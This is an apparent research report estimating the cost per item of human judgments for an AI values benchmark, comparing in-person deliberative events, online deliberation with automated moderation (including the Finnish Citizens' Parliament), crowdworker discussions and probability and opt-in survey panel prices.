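| One AHRQ Citizens' Panel, planned 2012, before overhead | Loose | 10 | 24 | About $21,000 | About $890 |
| One AHRQ Citizens' Panel, planned 2012, before overhead | Strict | 5 | 24 | About $43,000 | About $1,780 |
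| UK local assembly, indicative | Loose | 75 | 50 | £880–£1,433 | £18–£29 |
| UK local assembly, indicative | Strict | 8 | 50 | £8,250–£13,438 | £165–£269 |

Cost per judgment is the better basis for comparison, because the Texas event collected 523 opinions on every proposal and the panel only 24. The British figures are the least reliable in the table, because Involve's budget covers preparation for one subject and would not pay for 75 separate briefings.

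### What limits the number

AHRQ planned 24 hours for the Citizens' Panel, but only eight and a half were for discussing the five topics, including the plenary sessions on obesity and hospitals. The rest were for introductions, an explanation of medical research, a panel of clinicians, meals, daily reviews, an open session and a final report.

A benchmark maker could drop some of this. The final report took three and a half hours, enough for two more topics at the same pace. Adding them would lower the strict price from $43,000 to about $31,000, before the cost of briefing people on them. Some of the saved time would have to go to private questionnaires, though, because the panel's guide has participants show their opinions publicly, by standing next to a written statement.

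The largest saving comes from giving each item less time. AHRQ's *Brief Citizens' Deliberation Facilitator's Guide* describes one of the shorter formats, a two-hour meeting on three variations of a single case.

| Item | Minutes of discussion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, one proposal, if groups shared the time evenly | 9–11 | Helena |
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation, one variation of a case | 20–30 | AHRQ |
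| Citizens' Panel: antibiotics, stents or statins | 60 | AHRQ |
| America in One Room, one issue, small groups only | 90 | Fishkin and colleagues |
| Citizens' Panel: choice of hospital, with plenary | 120 | AHRQ |
| Dutch forum, one kind of care | 120–180 | *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* |
| Citizens' Panel: obesity, with plenary | 210 | AHRQ |

Each of the longer discussions covers several questions. In the hour on antibiotics, for example, AHRQ wanted participants to form views on parents' freedom to choose, the severity of the illness, the doctor's duties, and when society may restrict treatment. A benchmark could make each of these a separate item with about fifteen minutes of discussion. The strict count is therefore somewhat too low, just as the loose count is somewhat too high.

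Fatigue also limits how many verdicts an event can yield, but these schedules show only how much work the organisers thought people could bear, not when tired participants start to give worse answers. America in One Room alternated small groups with expert sessions, and AHRQ told its facilitators to get people up and moving between rooms so that they wouldn't get bored. Organisers have since fitted more subjects into a weekend. Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) reports results on at least six policy areas, including education, housing and immigration, from a Pennsylvania event of similar length.

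Memory may also affect the ratings. The Texas participants rated all 47 proposals just before they went home on Sunday, a day or two after some of the discussions. A benchmark maker could instead collect ratings after each session at little extra cost.

### What it costs to brief people on one item

AHRQ budgeted $368,624 for educational materials, or about $74,000 for each of the five case studies. (The materials group stents and statins together under heart disease. If they are a single case, the figure rises to about $92,000.)

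With this money, the team produced AHRQ's *Preparing for the Community Forum* (an 11-page booklet about medical research and health costs) and 24 pages of case studies, excluding duplicates. That comes to roughly $10,500 per page, although the budget may also have paid for slides, a video and several rounds of checking.

The case on children's colds shows what preparing a case involves. It explains the difference between viral and bacterial infections, the paediatricians' guidelines, and why some doctors ignore them. The reader then chooses among three statements. A second part describes how overuse of antibiotics led to infections that are hard to treat, and the reader chooses again. The case takes four pages, and somebody had to find and check the medical evidence behind it.

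A short benchmark scenario would need much less briefing material. The America in One Room briefing booklet covered 47 proposals in 55 to 60 pages, depending on the source, which is a little over a page per proposal, including the background on each issue. At AHRQ's rate, one page for each benchmark item would cost about $10,500.

A deliberated judgment could probably be produced for less. Suppose a writer spends two days on an item and two reviewers with opposing views each spend half a day checking it. Those 24 hours would cost $1,800 at $75 an hour, the rate the hypothetical benchmark paid its moderators. Both the time and the rate are assumptions. The benchmark allowed $200 per item, which would pay for less than three hours at that rate. That might be enough for a fifth question on a subject such as chatbot romance, when the background already exists, but not for a new subject.

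Some items need few facts. For example, most people need no statistics to discuss whether one should tell a comforting lie to a dying friend. They would still need a fair statement of each side, which the reviewers are there to ensure.

Briefing costs matter more when organisers stop asking everybody the same questions. A benchmark doesn't need 523 opinions on each item. If 48 are enough, as in the hypothetical benchmark, the 24,581 ratings from Texas could have covered about 512 items, at $5,900 each. But 465 of those items would be new and need their own briefings. These would cost $837,000 at $1,800 each. At AHRQ's rate of about $10,500 for a page, they would cost $4.9 million, which is more than the whole event cost.

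### Are policy events the wrong model?

A benchmark maker could reasonably object to all of these comparisons. Immigration and heart disease are huge subjects, while a benchmark item may be a scenario of a hundred words. People don't need to meet for a whole weekend to decide whether a chatbot should flirt with a user.

AHRQ's Brief Citizens' Deliberation is a fairly good test of this objection because it resembles a session on benchmark items. Participants read a page about hospitals with different death rates, chose which of three statements came closest to their own view, and explained their choices to one another. They then considered the costs, and finally imagined they were a town council choosing a health plan. The three discussions took 30, 20 and 25 minutes. Introductions, background and a summary took the remaining 45 minutes.

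Dividing the two hours by three gives 40 minutes per variation. At the trial's average hourly cost, each judgment would cost about $247, one-seventh of the strict figure for the Citizens' Panel but twice the loose figure for America in One Room. The true cost was probably higher, since short meetings tend to cost more per hour. The three variations also shared one background presentation, whereas three unrelated scenarios would each need their own.

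*MCDA-based deliberation to value health states* describes a pilot study in which people deliberated about the value of different states of health, which are more abstract than policy proposals. Researchers usually give this task to survey respondents. The organisers kept the information concise and let participants ask questions as they arose, but the evaluation found that people might need further information while deciding. These participants had backgrounds in decision making and public health, so a random sample of citizens might need more help.

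*Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life*, an analysis of the same pilot, suggests longer sessions and smaller groups. Longer sessions would mainly help people agree on an answer, which a benchmark based on private ratings doesn't require. Smaller groups could make discussion more balanced, but a benchmark maker would have to pay more moderators.

The objection is right about the length of the event and probably about the resort. It is weaker on the cost per minute, because short items still need participants, moderators and fair background material. Meta's forum on chatbot behaviour has also already used the format for items like these.

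### From $1,500 to $92,000

The cost of a verdict is the number of people multiplied by the hours of event time per item and the cost per participant-hour. The table below uses 48 people per verdict, the pace of three real events, and the previous section's range of $100 to $400 per participant-hour. The results are calculated from these figures in US dollars and are not adjusted for inflation between the events.

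| Estimate | Event time per item | Cost per participant-hour | Cost per judgment | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, at the pace of America in One Room | 19 minutes | $100 | $32 | About $1,500 |
| Middle, at the pace of Brief Citizens' Deliberation | 40 minutes | $200 | $133 | $6,400 |
| High, at the pace of the Citizens' Panel | 4.8 hours | $400 | $1,920 | About $92,000 |

The low estimate assumes a cheap event and counts proposals that may have been discussed for only a few minutes. It also assumes that the items share a subject. If each item needed its own $1,800 briefing, the low estimate would more than double, while the high one would rise by only 2%. A very small event would cost more than the table indicates.

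The hypothetical benchmark's $1,450 per verdict is just below this range. That figure is based on a comfortable half hour per item, but only $60 per participant-hour.

The time per item affects the estimate most. It varies by a factor of 15 between the low and high rows, while the hourly cost varies by a factor of four. A benchmark maker should therefore decide how many minutes of discussion an item needs before looking for a cheaper venue.

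## How far do online meetings, automated moderation and paid online workers lower the cost?

Meeting online and using software to moderate the discussion can cut the cost of a deliberative event by about a third, and perhaps by two-fifths for a small local one. Organisers still spend as much on participants' time and briefing materials. Paid online workers will discuss an item for a few dollars, but they get only a few minutes and no briefing.

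### Which cost lines disappear

In the cost formula, an online meeting lowers the recruitment cost, r, by removing fares and hotel bills. It also saves the organisers the cost of rooms and catering. Automated moderation lowers m, the hourly cost of a moderator. The number of people, their time on each item, their hourly pay and the briefing cost stay the same.

The table applies both changes to Involve's indicative budget for a local assembly of 50 people. The last two columns are arithmetic.

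| Line | In person | Online, human moderators | Online, automated moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | £20,000–£30,000 | Stays, minus fares | Stays, minus fares |
| Experts' expenses | £500–£1,500 | Stays | Stays |
| Venue, catering and accessibility | £7,500–£15,000 | Goes | Goes |
| Preparation and design | £15,000–£25,000 | Stays | Stays |
| Facilitators and support staff | £20,000–£30,000 | Stays | Mostly goes |
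| Reporting | £3,000–£6,000 | Stays | Stays |
| Total | £66,000–£107,500 | £58,500–£92,500 | £38,500–£62,500 |

Going online saves 11% to 14%, and automated moderation brings the saving to about 42%. The last column overstates this saving because it removes all facilitation costs, though someone would still have to help participants whose microphones don't work. The totals also include travel fares that online participants wouldn't need, because Involve doesn't separate fares from recruitment costs, so the two errors partly cancel out.

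Online meetings and automated moderation would have saved less in the two Australian health deliberations. Rooms, food, flights and accommodation came to about A$26,000, or 14% of the total cost, and facilitation to 10%. Transcription software could also have replaced the stenographer, who cost another 8%. Together, these items account for 32% of the total. Salaries and project management, which made up 43%, would have remained.

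An event that flies people across a country, as America in One Room did, has more to gain.

### How Stanford's platform works without a moderator

Stanford University's online deliberation platform runs video meetings that follow the format of a deliberative poll. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical session.

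The organiser recruits a sample through a polling firm and writes an agenda of three to six items, each with balanced arguments for and against. The software then randomly assigns participants to rooms of 5 to 12 people. They watch a welcome message and a short film about the controls, and introduce themselves.

Anyone who wants to speak presses a button to join a queue that everyone can see. Each speaker has up to 45 seconds. An audio or video prompt introduces each agenda item, and the main arguments stay on the screen while people talk. Any participant can propose moving on, and the software opens the next item when a majority agrees or time runs out.

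When someone has been silent for a long time, a message on their screen encourages them to contribute. Gelauff and colleagues found that these nudges made people 65% more likely to ask to speak within the next 30 seconds. GPT-4, a now outdated language model, rated the prompted remarks about as good as unprompted ones.

At the end, participants propose questions, rank them, and vote on two to send to a panel of experts. Participants from all the rooms then join a plenary session to hear the answers.

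People still have to recruit the participants, write the arguments and find the experts. An administrative team also helps with technical problems, supervises the discussions and steps in when somebody misbehaves.

#### What the platform saves

*Online Deliberation Platform*, from Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, lists the system's features and a contact email but no price. Gelauff and colleagues say that automated moderation reduces costs but not by how much, though the saving can be estimated from the size of the rooms.

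The typical room at events in the data had eight or nine people. In a room of eight, a human moderator paid US$75 an hour, the rate in the hypothetical benchmark, would cost about $9 per participant-hour. If one administrator at the same rate supervises ten such rooms, the cost falls to about $1. The saving of about $8 is small compared with the $100 to $400 per participant-hour that most real events cost.

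Automated moderation matters more for the size of an event. One part of a 2022 deliberation with Meta about bullying in virtual reality involved 698 North Americans and filled 221 rooms over four sessions. Without automation, the organizers would have had to recruit, train and schedule moderators for 221 meetings for this part alone. The whole event covered 32 countries in their own languages.

Cheaper moderation also makes smaller groups more economical. With human moderators and answers that are only slightly alike within groups (ρ = 0.02), the best group size in the hypothetical benchmark was about ten. If a moderator costs a tenth as much, the same calculation gives about three. An organiser might still prefer groups of eight, because the calculation covers only statistical precision, and a participant in a group of three hears just two other points of view.

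#### How much people say

The platform keeps a transcript of what people say under each agenda item, so organisers can check whether each group discussed every item. The schedule of America in One Room doesn't show this.

Each person seems to say fairly little. At a 2021 event on climate change and voting systems, Gelauff and colleagues counted 6,232 contributions in 116 rooms, excluding introductions, questions for the experts and anything shorter than 100 characters. That is about 54 per room, or six per person. If each agenda had the usual three to six items, each person made one or two substantial remarks per item. In the North American part of the Meta event, the figure was closer to one.

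This is an average, and listening is part of deliberation too. But if a benchmark maker adds items to the agenda to lower the cost per item, participants will soon be voting on items they never spoke about.

Language models can take over other work too. In the same study, GPT-4's ratings of contributions were closer to the average human rating than a single annotator's were, although groups of three annotators did better than GPT-4. The Habermas Machine, from 2024, does drafting that might otherwise fall to a facilitator. Participants still have to give their opinions and read the result, so the organiser has to pay for their time.

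### The Finnish experiment

The cheaper formats save money only if they produce much the same answers as the more expensive ones. The best test of this is the Citizens' Parliament, a deliberative poll held in Finland in November 2023. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), a report to the Finnish parliament, describes how it worked.

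The organisers invited 30,000 people at random, and 671 took part for one weekend each. They discussed four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that had each collected at least 50,000 signatures. Two were about drugs and two about fuel taxes. A lottery assigned each participant to one of three formats:

- 237 met online on Stanford's platform, with the automated moderator.
- 234 met online with human moderators.
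- 200 met face to face at a hotel in Helsinki, with human moderators.

The online and hotel meetings were otherwise nearly identical. Participants met in groups of about ten, received the same briefing pack, and questioned nine experts over three hearings. The same moderators worked in both settings, after four training events.

#### What the Finnish formats cost

Everyone received €200, and the hotel group also got travel, accommodation and meals. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* quotes Kaisa Herne, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the automated format is "considerably less expensive". Herne doesn't give an amount.

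As a partial estimate, dividing the €200 payment by four initiatives gives €50 per judgment, so a verdict from 48 people would cost €2,400 in honoraria under any of the three formats. Assuming the hotel, meals and fares came to €250 per person, also divided by four, each face-to-face verdict would cost another €3,000.

Automated moderation would also save the moderators' fees. The 237 people in that format made up about 24 groups, each of which would otherwise have needed a moderator all weekend. But the organisers still had to write the briefing pack, have eight specialists check it, and translate everything, since Finland has two national languages.

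Recruitment went unusually well. The first round of invitations brought 2,333 volunteers, and the organisers sent about 45 invitations for each person who attended, compared with 650 per seat in Burnaby. Meeting online didn't cause this difference, because the lottery assigned people to a format from a single pool of recruits.

#### Whether the answers matched

Herne and Grönlund conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that the format did not affect the outcomes overall. People learned in all three formats, and their opinions moved in the same direction.

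A benchmark, though, uses the final answer as its label, so the direction in which people moved matters much less. Jäske (2024), a researcher on the project, presented preliminary results with the average ratings before and after deliberation, on a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

| Proposal | Online, automated | Online, human moderator | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
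| Allow a trial of supervised drug consumption rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish the annual tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |

On the two drug questions, the automated format's results were within half a point of the face-to-face results, and slightly closer to them than the human-moderated online results were. On fuel prices, the automated groups ended at 7.1 and the face-to-face groups at 5.2. A benchmark maker would have recorded clear support using the automated format and near-neutrality using the face-to-face one.

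The 1.9-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3. The automated groups started out half a point more favourable, which explains only part of the gap.

Jäske observes that fuel taxation was technical and difficult, while drug policy was easier to discuss. The automated groups also learned a little less, with their average score on the knowledge questions rising from 31% to 51%, compared with 32% to 58% in the online groups with human moderators. Human moderators may have helped by noticing when a group had misunderstood a tax, but they had instructions to intervene only over silence, domination or disrespect, so this explanation is a guess.

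Participants also rated the automated moderator the least fair of the three and felt less heard in its groups. Still, over 90% of all participants were satisfied with the event.

The result is fairly encouraging for most value questions, because a question about how a chatbot should treat a lonely user is more like drug policy than fuel taxation. A benchmark with technical items should probably pay for human moderators, or at least test a few items with both human and automated moderation first.

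### Nesta's workshops

The British research foundation Nesta compared online and in-person workshops, using human facilitators for both. Its *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports on 36 workshops about AI in public services, held between July and November 2025. Eighteen took place in Newcastle, Birmingham and London, and eighteen online. Nesta randomly assigned 280 participants to the workshops, which lasted three and a half hours and had the same content and core team of facilitators.

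Participants' opinions shifted by about the same amount online and in person, an average of 0.39 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Their ratings of the discussion didn't differ detectably either. In-person participants enjoyed themselves slightly more, rating the workshops 9.26 out of 10 compared with 8.75 online.

Nesta concludes that online workshops are as good on the measures that matter and cost less, but doesn't say how much less. This is plausible, and the Finnish drug results support it, but there are reasons for caution. The average rating of discussion quality was 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for either format to score higher. Nesta ran the workshops on its own platform, Zeitgeist, and the article ends by inviting organisations to commission deliberations from Nesta. The five attitudes Nesta measured were also general, such as trust in public-sector AI, while the Finnish difference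 appeared in answers to a specific proposal.

#### Experts and empty seats

In the same workshops, Nesta tested another cost by including questions and answers with an independent AI expert in only half of the sessions. The expert made almost no difference to what people concluded or how worthwhile they found the session.

If this holds elsewhere, an organiser could save something like the 9% that the Australian deliberations spent on expert witnesses. Experts would still have work to do beforehand, so dropping their live appearance would not remove the cost of briefing participants. In Nesta's process, participants watch videos about the technology, which Nesta says are checked for accuracy and balance.

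A shorter Nesta format shows roughly how many items fit into an online session. In 2024, Nesta held 45 sessions of 90 minutes, some online and some in libraries and community centres. Each had up to 12 residents, who considered three or four solutions to a problem such as flooding or water scarcity. If a session covered only one problem, each solution got 22 to 30 minutes, including the videos and voting.

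Nearly 300 people took part, fewer than seven per session. A facilitator costs the same whether seven people come or twelve, so budgeting for full rooms of twelve would have understated the facilitation cost per person by about 40%. Software helps here because it can combine half-empty rooms at the start without leaving a paid moderator idle.

### Crowdworkers who talk for six minutes

*Judgment Sieve* paid workers $20 for an hour of discussions. The workers judged how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. It divided 50 items of each kind into sets of ten and recruited four discussion workers per set.

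Forty workers at $20 each cost $800, or $8 for each of the 100 items. Workers who joined extra discussions received a $4 bonus, and if all forty had earned it, the price would have been $9.60 per item. Both figures exclude the platform's fees.

That $8 pays for four people's judgments, or $2 each. At that rate, 48 people would cost $96 per item, which is 16% of the $600 in honoraria for 48 people in the hypothetical benchmark.

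The price also excludes a human operator, who watched the waiting area and matched workers with partners while software ran the rooms. If an operator earning $75 an hour handled one set of four workers at a time, staffing the ten sets would add $750, or $7.50 per item, nearly doubling the price. An operator who handled several sets at once would cost less per item, but getting four strangers online at the same time is harder than arranging ordinary crowdwork.

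#### What happens in six minutes

A worker first rates the item alone. The software then opens a text chat with one or two partners and displays everyone's ratings on the same scale. The workers explain their ratings and write a guideline that would settle similar cases. They can't leave until somebody has proposed one.

The six minutes per item in the discussion task include rating, talking and writing the guideline. Workers who only rated items earned a median of $13.50 to $15.90 an hour. If those rates include their small payments for training and finishing, these workers took 22 to 26 minutes for ten items, or between two and three minutes each. Someone in the discussion task who rated at the same speed would have less than four minutes per item left for the other work.

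The guidelines were the main product. After merging duplicates and tidying the wording, the researchers had eleven, five for toxic comments and six for word pairs. Under one guideline, statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. Separate workers then rated all the items again using the guidelines.

On the tenth of items with the most disagreement (only five of 50), the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for toxic comments. Across all the items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly.

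This suggests saving money by collecting quick ratings on everything and paying for discussion only where people disagree. That makes sense for word pairs but is riskier for value questions, because people can agree on an answer that they would abandon after some thought. Before deliberation, the Finns gave the fuel-price proposal an average of 7.3, the highest of the four proposals, and the face-to-face groups moved away from it the furthest.

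#### Does this count as deliberation?

The workers in *Judgment Sieve* discussed the items but received no balanced information, so $8 is not the price of a deliberated verdict.

This standard may be too strict for small items, since judging whether a comment is rude doesn't require a briefing booklet. The workers also had a reasonable share of the conversation. Four minutes split among three people is 80 seconds each, compared with about 40 seconds per proposal for a participant in America in One Room, although typing is slower than speaking.

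The objection holds for some items. When raters found a toxic comment hard to judge, they were usually missing the comment it replied to. Adding that comment, which was already in the dataset, reduced uncertainty by 26% on the most ambiguous toxicity items. For such items, people may need only one extra sentence of briefing.

The cheap format works less well for questions whose consequences people may not have considered. Three workers who have never thought about how relying on a chatbot for company affects a person can talk for four minutes without mentioning those effects. A group of eight is more likely to include someone who raises them, and a written briefing can make sure they are covered. For a value benchmark, the format needs at least a short briefing and a somewhat larger group. Even a modest briefing, at $200 for the hypothetical benchmark, costs 25 times the $8 paid to the workers.

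### The price of an online verdict

The table below estimates the cost of one verdict from 48 people, split into six rooms of eight, in a benchmark of 100 items. Amounts are in US dollars and are not adjusted for inflation between sources. The totals are calculated from these amounts.

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/K, fixed cost | $20,000 / 100 = $200 | $50,000 / 100 = $500 | $100,000 / 100 = $1,000 |
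| b, briefing | $200 | $1,800 | $10,500 |
| N·r/q, recruitment | 48 × $5 / 5 = $48 | 48 × $71 / 8 = $426 | 48 × $71 / 4 = $852 |
| N·t·w, honoraria | 48 × 0.2 × $20 = $192 | 48 × 0.5 × $25 = $600 | 48 × 2 × $25 = $2,400 |
| (N/g)·t·m, moderation | 6 × 0.2 × $7.50 = $9 | 6 × 0.5 × $7.50 = $23 | 6 × 2 × $75 = $900 |
| Cost per verdict | About $650 | About $3,350 | About $15,650 |
| Cost per judgment | About $14 | About $70 | About $326 |

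In the low case, crowdworkers earn the same hourly pay as in *Judgment Sieve*, but they get twelve minutes per item and a short briefing on a subject the organisers have already researched. The assumed $5 for recruitment covers training and some no-shows.

In the middle case, a recruited sample spends half an hour on each item, close to the slowest pace in Nesta's 90-minute sessions. Recruitment costs $71 per person who attends and briefing costs $1,800 per item, as estimated earlier. As in the low case, one administrator supervises ten automated rooms.

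The high case resembles the Finnish online format with human moderators. Each person judges four items and earns $50 per item, about what the Finns received per initiative. The briefing costs as much as one page of AHRQ's educational materials.

The fixed costs, which cover staff, software and technical support, are the least certain part of the table. The real events with published accounts had far fewer participants than the 600 that the middle case needs. At about $140 per participant-hour, the middle case is within the range for real events. The low case, at about $68, is below that range and leaves little money for expenses the organisers overlooked.

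Human moderators would raise the middle price by $202, or 6%. Given what happened with fuel prices in Finland, that is reasonable for items with technical content, if the organisers can find and train enough moderators.

Briefing is the largest cost in the middle and high cases, and meeting online does not reduce it. If five items in the middle case shared one $1,800 briefing, the cost of each verdict would fall by $1,440, to about $1,900. That saves seven times as much as replacing the moderators with software, but it works only for a benchmark whose items are closely related.

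## What does a survey answer cost per item?

One American adult's answer to a one-line question costs about $1 from a probability panel, a standing group of people a survey firm recruited by random sampling. An answer from an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves, costs about half that or less. By comparison, a judgment from online deliberation cost about $70 in the middle case.

### Three ways of charging

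Survey firms charge by the question, by the minute or by the completed interview.

In an omnibus survey, several clients share one questionnaire and one sample, and each pays by the question. NORC runs one on AmeriSpeak, its probability panel. In March 2026 it charged $1,000 for each of a client's first five questions, $850 for each of the next five, and $750 for each one after that, with a three-question minimum. Each question goes to 1,000 adults. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* and SSRS's *National Omnibus Survey*, which also use probability panels, start at the same price per question.

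The University of Southern California charges by the minute for its probability panel of about 15,000 people. The Center for Economic and Social Research's *Understanding America Study* (2024) lists a rate of $3 per respondent per minute for the first 500 respondents and $2.50 for the rest, plus a $2,000 fee. A 15-minute survey of 1,000 people costs $43,250. Respondents receive about a third of the per-minute rate.

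The American research organisation RAND charged $2,000 in 2026 to put a simple question to 2,000 adults, according to its *Omnibus Surveys FAQ*. That is $1 per answer. The question should take no more than about 20 seconds, and at that length the price is about $3 per minute of a respondent's time.

Some opt-in panels charge per completed interview. Centiment, a panel vendor, advertised a ten-question survey of the general US population at $1.25 per person in late 2024, though it has since replaced that price list. A six-minute survey of managers who buy computer systems cost $8 per person, presumably because they are harder to find.

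### What the prices come to per item

Some survey firms count several benchmark items as one question. NORC and Ipsos count up to four statements on one rating scale as a single question. YouGov's *US Omnibus Surveys*, which use an opt-in panel, allow up to three. RAND counts each statement as a separate question.

The omnibus rows below assume that a client buys ten questions at once. YouGov charged a $300 entry fee plus $500 per question in March 2026. The Ipsos row applies the discount in Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Omnibus* (2024), which lowered the price to $750 per question from the sixth question onward. The last two columns are calculated, and the RAND row uses half the price of RAND's 2,000-person sample.

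| Survey | Recruitment | Year of price | Cost per item, 1,000 respondents | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, separate questions | Probability | 2026 | $925 | $0.93 |
| NORC, four statements per question | Probability | 2026 | $231 | $0.23 |
| Ipsos, separate questions | Probability | 2024 | $875 | $0.88 |
| RAND, separate questions | Probability | 2026 | $1,000 | $1.00 |
| Center for Economic and Social Research, 45 questions in 15 minutes | Probability | 2024 | $961 | $0.96 |
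| YouGov, separate questions | Opt-in | 2026 | $530 | $0.53 |
| YouGov, three statements per question | Opt-in | 2026 | $177 | $0.18 |
| Centiment, ten questions in two minutes | Opt-in | 2024 | $125 | $0.13 |

YouGov charges $500 per question for 1,000 adults and $750 for 2,000, so answers cost 50 cents each for the first thousand and 25 cents each for the second.

These are list prices, and the cost of running a survey is less predictable. In *Examining Variation in Survey Costs across Surveys*, Olson, Stevenson and colleagues (2024) used accounts from two academic survey centres and found that the cost per completed questionnaire varied substantially between surveys.

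### Interviews in person

Face-to-face surveys cost far more. *Assessing the Implications of a Mode Change* (Hillygus, Valentino and colleagues, 2017) reports costs for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. In 2016 the survey cost about $3,050 per person interviewed face to face and $400 per person who filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer. In 2012 the costs were about $2,000 and $230. These figures exclude staffing and overhead, which the omnibus prices presumably cover.

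Each judgment costs far less than a whole interview because the questionnaire is long. According to the ANES methodology report for 2020, respondents typically spent over an hour answering hundreds of questions. Assuming each 2016 respondent answered 300 questions, a judgment collected face to face cost about $10, and an item answered by 1,000 respondents cost about $10,200. A judgment from the self-completed version cost about $1.33. If respondents answered twice as many questions, these costs would halve.

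In the 2022 General Social Survey, another long-running American survey, researchers tested whether starting with interviewers changes the answers. They randomly assigned households to receive either an interviewer's visit or a web invitation first (NORC, *Mode-Sequencing Insights from the General Social Survey*, 2024). People who didn't respond could then be offered the other method, but interviewers followed up only about a fifth of those who had ignored the web invitation. A completed interview cost about 50% more when the interviewer came first. After the follow-up, fewer than 4% of the differences in answers between the two groups were statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

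Before the follow-up, it was 30%. A web questionnaire alone would therefore have given noticeably different results, so the cheaper design still needed some expensive interviewer visits.

Even large academic surveys are moving away from interviewers. The European Social Survey plans to use only web and paper questionnaires from its thirteenth round, because costs keep rising, response rates have fallen, and few fieldwork agencies still bid for the work. A benchmark maker has little reason to commission new face-to-face interviews.

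### Why a moral scenario costs more

RAND limits adult questions on its omnibus survey to about 20 seconds and a ninth-grade reading level, and prices more complex questions separately. A 160-word moral scenario takes 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If thinking and answering take another 20 seconds, the item takes a minute.

At the Understanding America Study's rates, a minute from each of 1,000 people costs $2,750 before the fee. That is three times the price of a 20-second question and about twelve times the price of one statement in a group of four on NORC's omnibus. Four long scenarios would not fit on the omnibus.

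Setting up the survey accounts for very little of this cost. According to RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing*, a five-minute survey of 1,000 parents cost $23,875 in July 2026, and a ten-minute survey cost $45,750. Each extra minute therefore cost $4,375, and only about $2,000 of the price was fixed. Cutting 40 words from a scenario saves ten seconds per person, or about $460 per item at the Understanding America Study's rates.

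The cost also depends on the question's format. In 2026, a question on an omnibus survey at Penn State cost $1,500 if people could pick one answer and $4,000 if they could tick any of ten, according to Lion Poll's *Per-Question Costs*.

In *Survey Costs*, Olson and colleagues warn that longer questionnaires may also lead more people to quit partway, or "break off", but none of the research at their workshop tested this. The risk seems small on an established panel. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 9,750 people in May and June, fewer than 1% of those who started broke off, but they were already used to Pew's surveys.

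Satisficing, or giving an acceptable answer without making the effort to think it through, is probably the bigger problem for moral scenarios. It is harder to detect than quitting, which leaves an obvious gap in the data, because a person who skims a scenario and picks the middle of the scale looks like someone with a moderate opinion. Hillygus and colleagues note that longer surveys encourage satisficing, and they suggest splitting long online questionnaires into shorter ones.

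An omnibus survey also has limited room. SSRS runs its omnibus twice a month and recommends it for surveys of 15 questions or fewer. At 15 questions per run, 1,000 separate questions would take nearly three years.

### Spreading 1,000 items over 5,000 people

At 20 seconds each, 1,000 items would take about five and a half hours, which is too long for one sitting, so respondents usually each get a random subset. The Center for Economic and Social Research offers to assign modules and hypothetical scenarios at random.

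Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and needs 100 answers to each, or 100,000 answers in total. If each person answers 20 items, the survey needs 5,000 respondents.

The table shows this survey's cost, calculated at the Understanding America Study's rates and at 50 cents a minute, which is roughly what Centiment's old prices work out to. The first version takes six minutes and 40 seconds, rounded up to seven minutes.

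| | One-line items, 20 seconds each | Scenarios, one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Length of survey | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Probability panel, total | $91,250 | $257,000 |
| Probability panel, per item | $91 | $257 |
| Probability panel, per judgment | $0.91 | $2.57 |
| Opt-in panel, total | $17,500 | $50,000 |
| Opt-in panel, per item | $18 | $50 |
| Opt-in panel, per judgment | $0.18 | $0.50 |

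Splitting the items saves money because the researcher can buy 100 judgments per item instead of 1,000, though the price of each judgment hardly changes. Getting 1,000 answers to every one-line item would take 50,000 respondents, when the panel has only 15,000 members, and would cost about $879,000.

An omnibus survey might be cheaper still. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Ipsos charged $4,000 for each of the first three questions put to 5,000 people and $3,000 for each additional question, so twenty questions would have cost $63,000. If Ipsos had shown each respondent one of 50 items at random in each question, the survey would have covered all 1,000 items with 100 answers each, at $63 per item. This option isn't on the price list, and Ipsos would probably have charged extra for the programming.

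A hundred answers give only a rough label. Survey firms count some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population, and this *weighting* produces a design effect much like the one in discussion groups. SSRS's *Economic Attitudes Survey Wave 6* sampled 1,031 people in March 2025 and had a design effect of 1.54 and a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. With the same design effect, 100 answers have a margin of about 12 points. If 60% of them support a proposal, true support could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%. That is enough to identify a lopsided majority, but a close question needs more people.

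Random subsets also make it hard to see how people's answers to different items are related. In this example, only about two of the 5,000 respondents would answer any particular pair of items. A researcher who wants to know whether people who accept comforting lies also accept flirtatious chatbots should put both items in the same fixed set. Fifty fixed sets of 20 items, each given to 100 people, would cost the same, but an unusual group of 100 would distort the results for all 20 items in its set.

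### What a known population means

A probability panel gives the buyer a sample from a known population, which online labour platforms don't. The firm starts from something like a list of home addresses, so it knows who could have been invited and can compare the people who answered with that population.

Most people invited to join a survey panel never do. Pew Research Center got answers from 87% of the panel members it sampled for the May and June survey, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join or later left. The American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) lists similar response rates for AmeriSpeak, from 2.3% to 3.3%. Weighting can correct for age or education, but it can't fully correct for whatever makes some people more willing than others to answer surveys.

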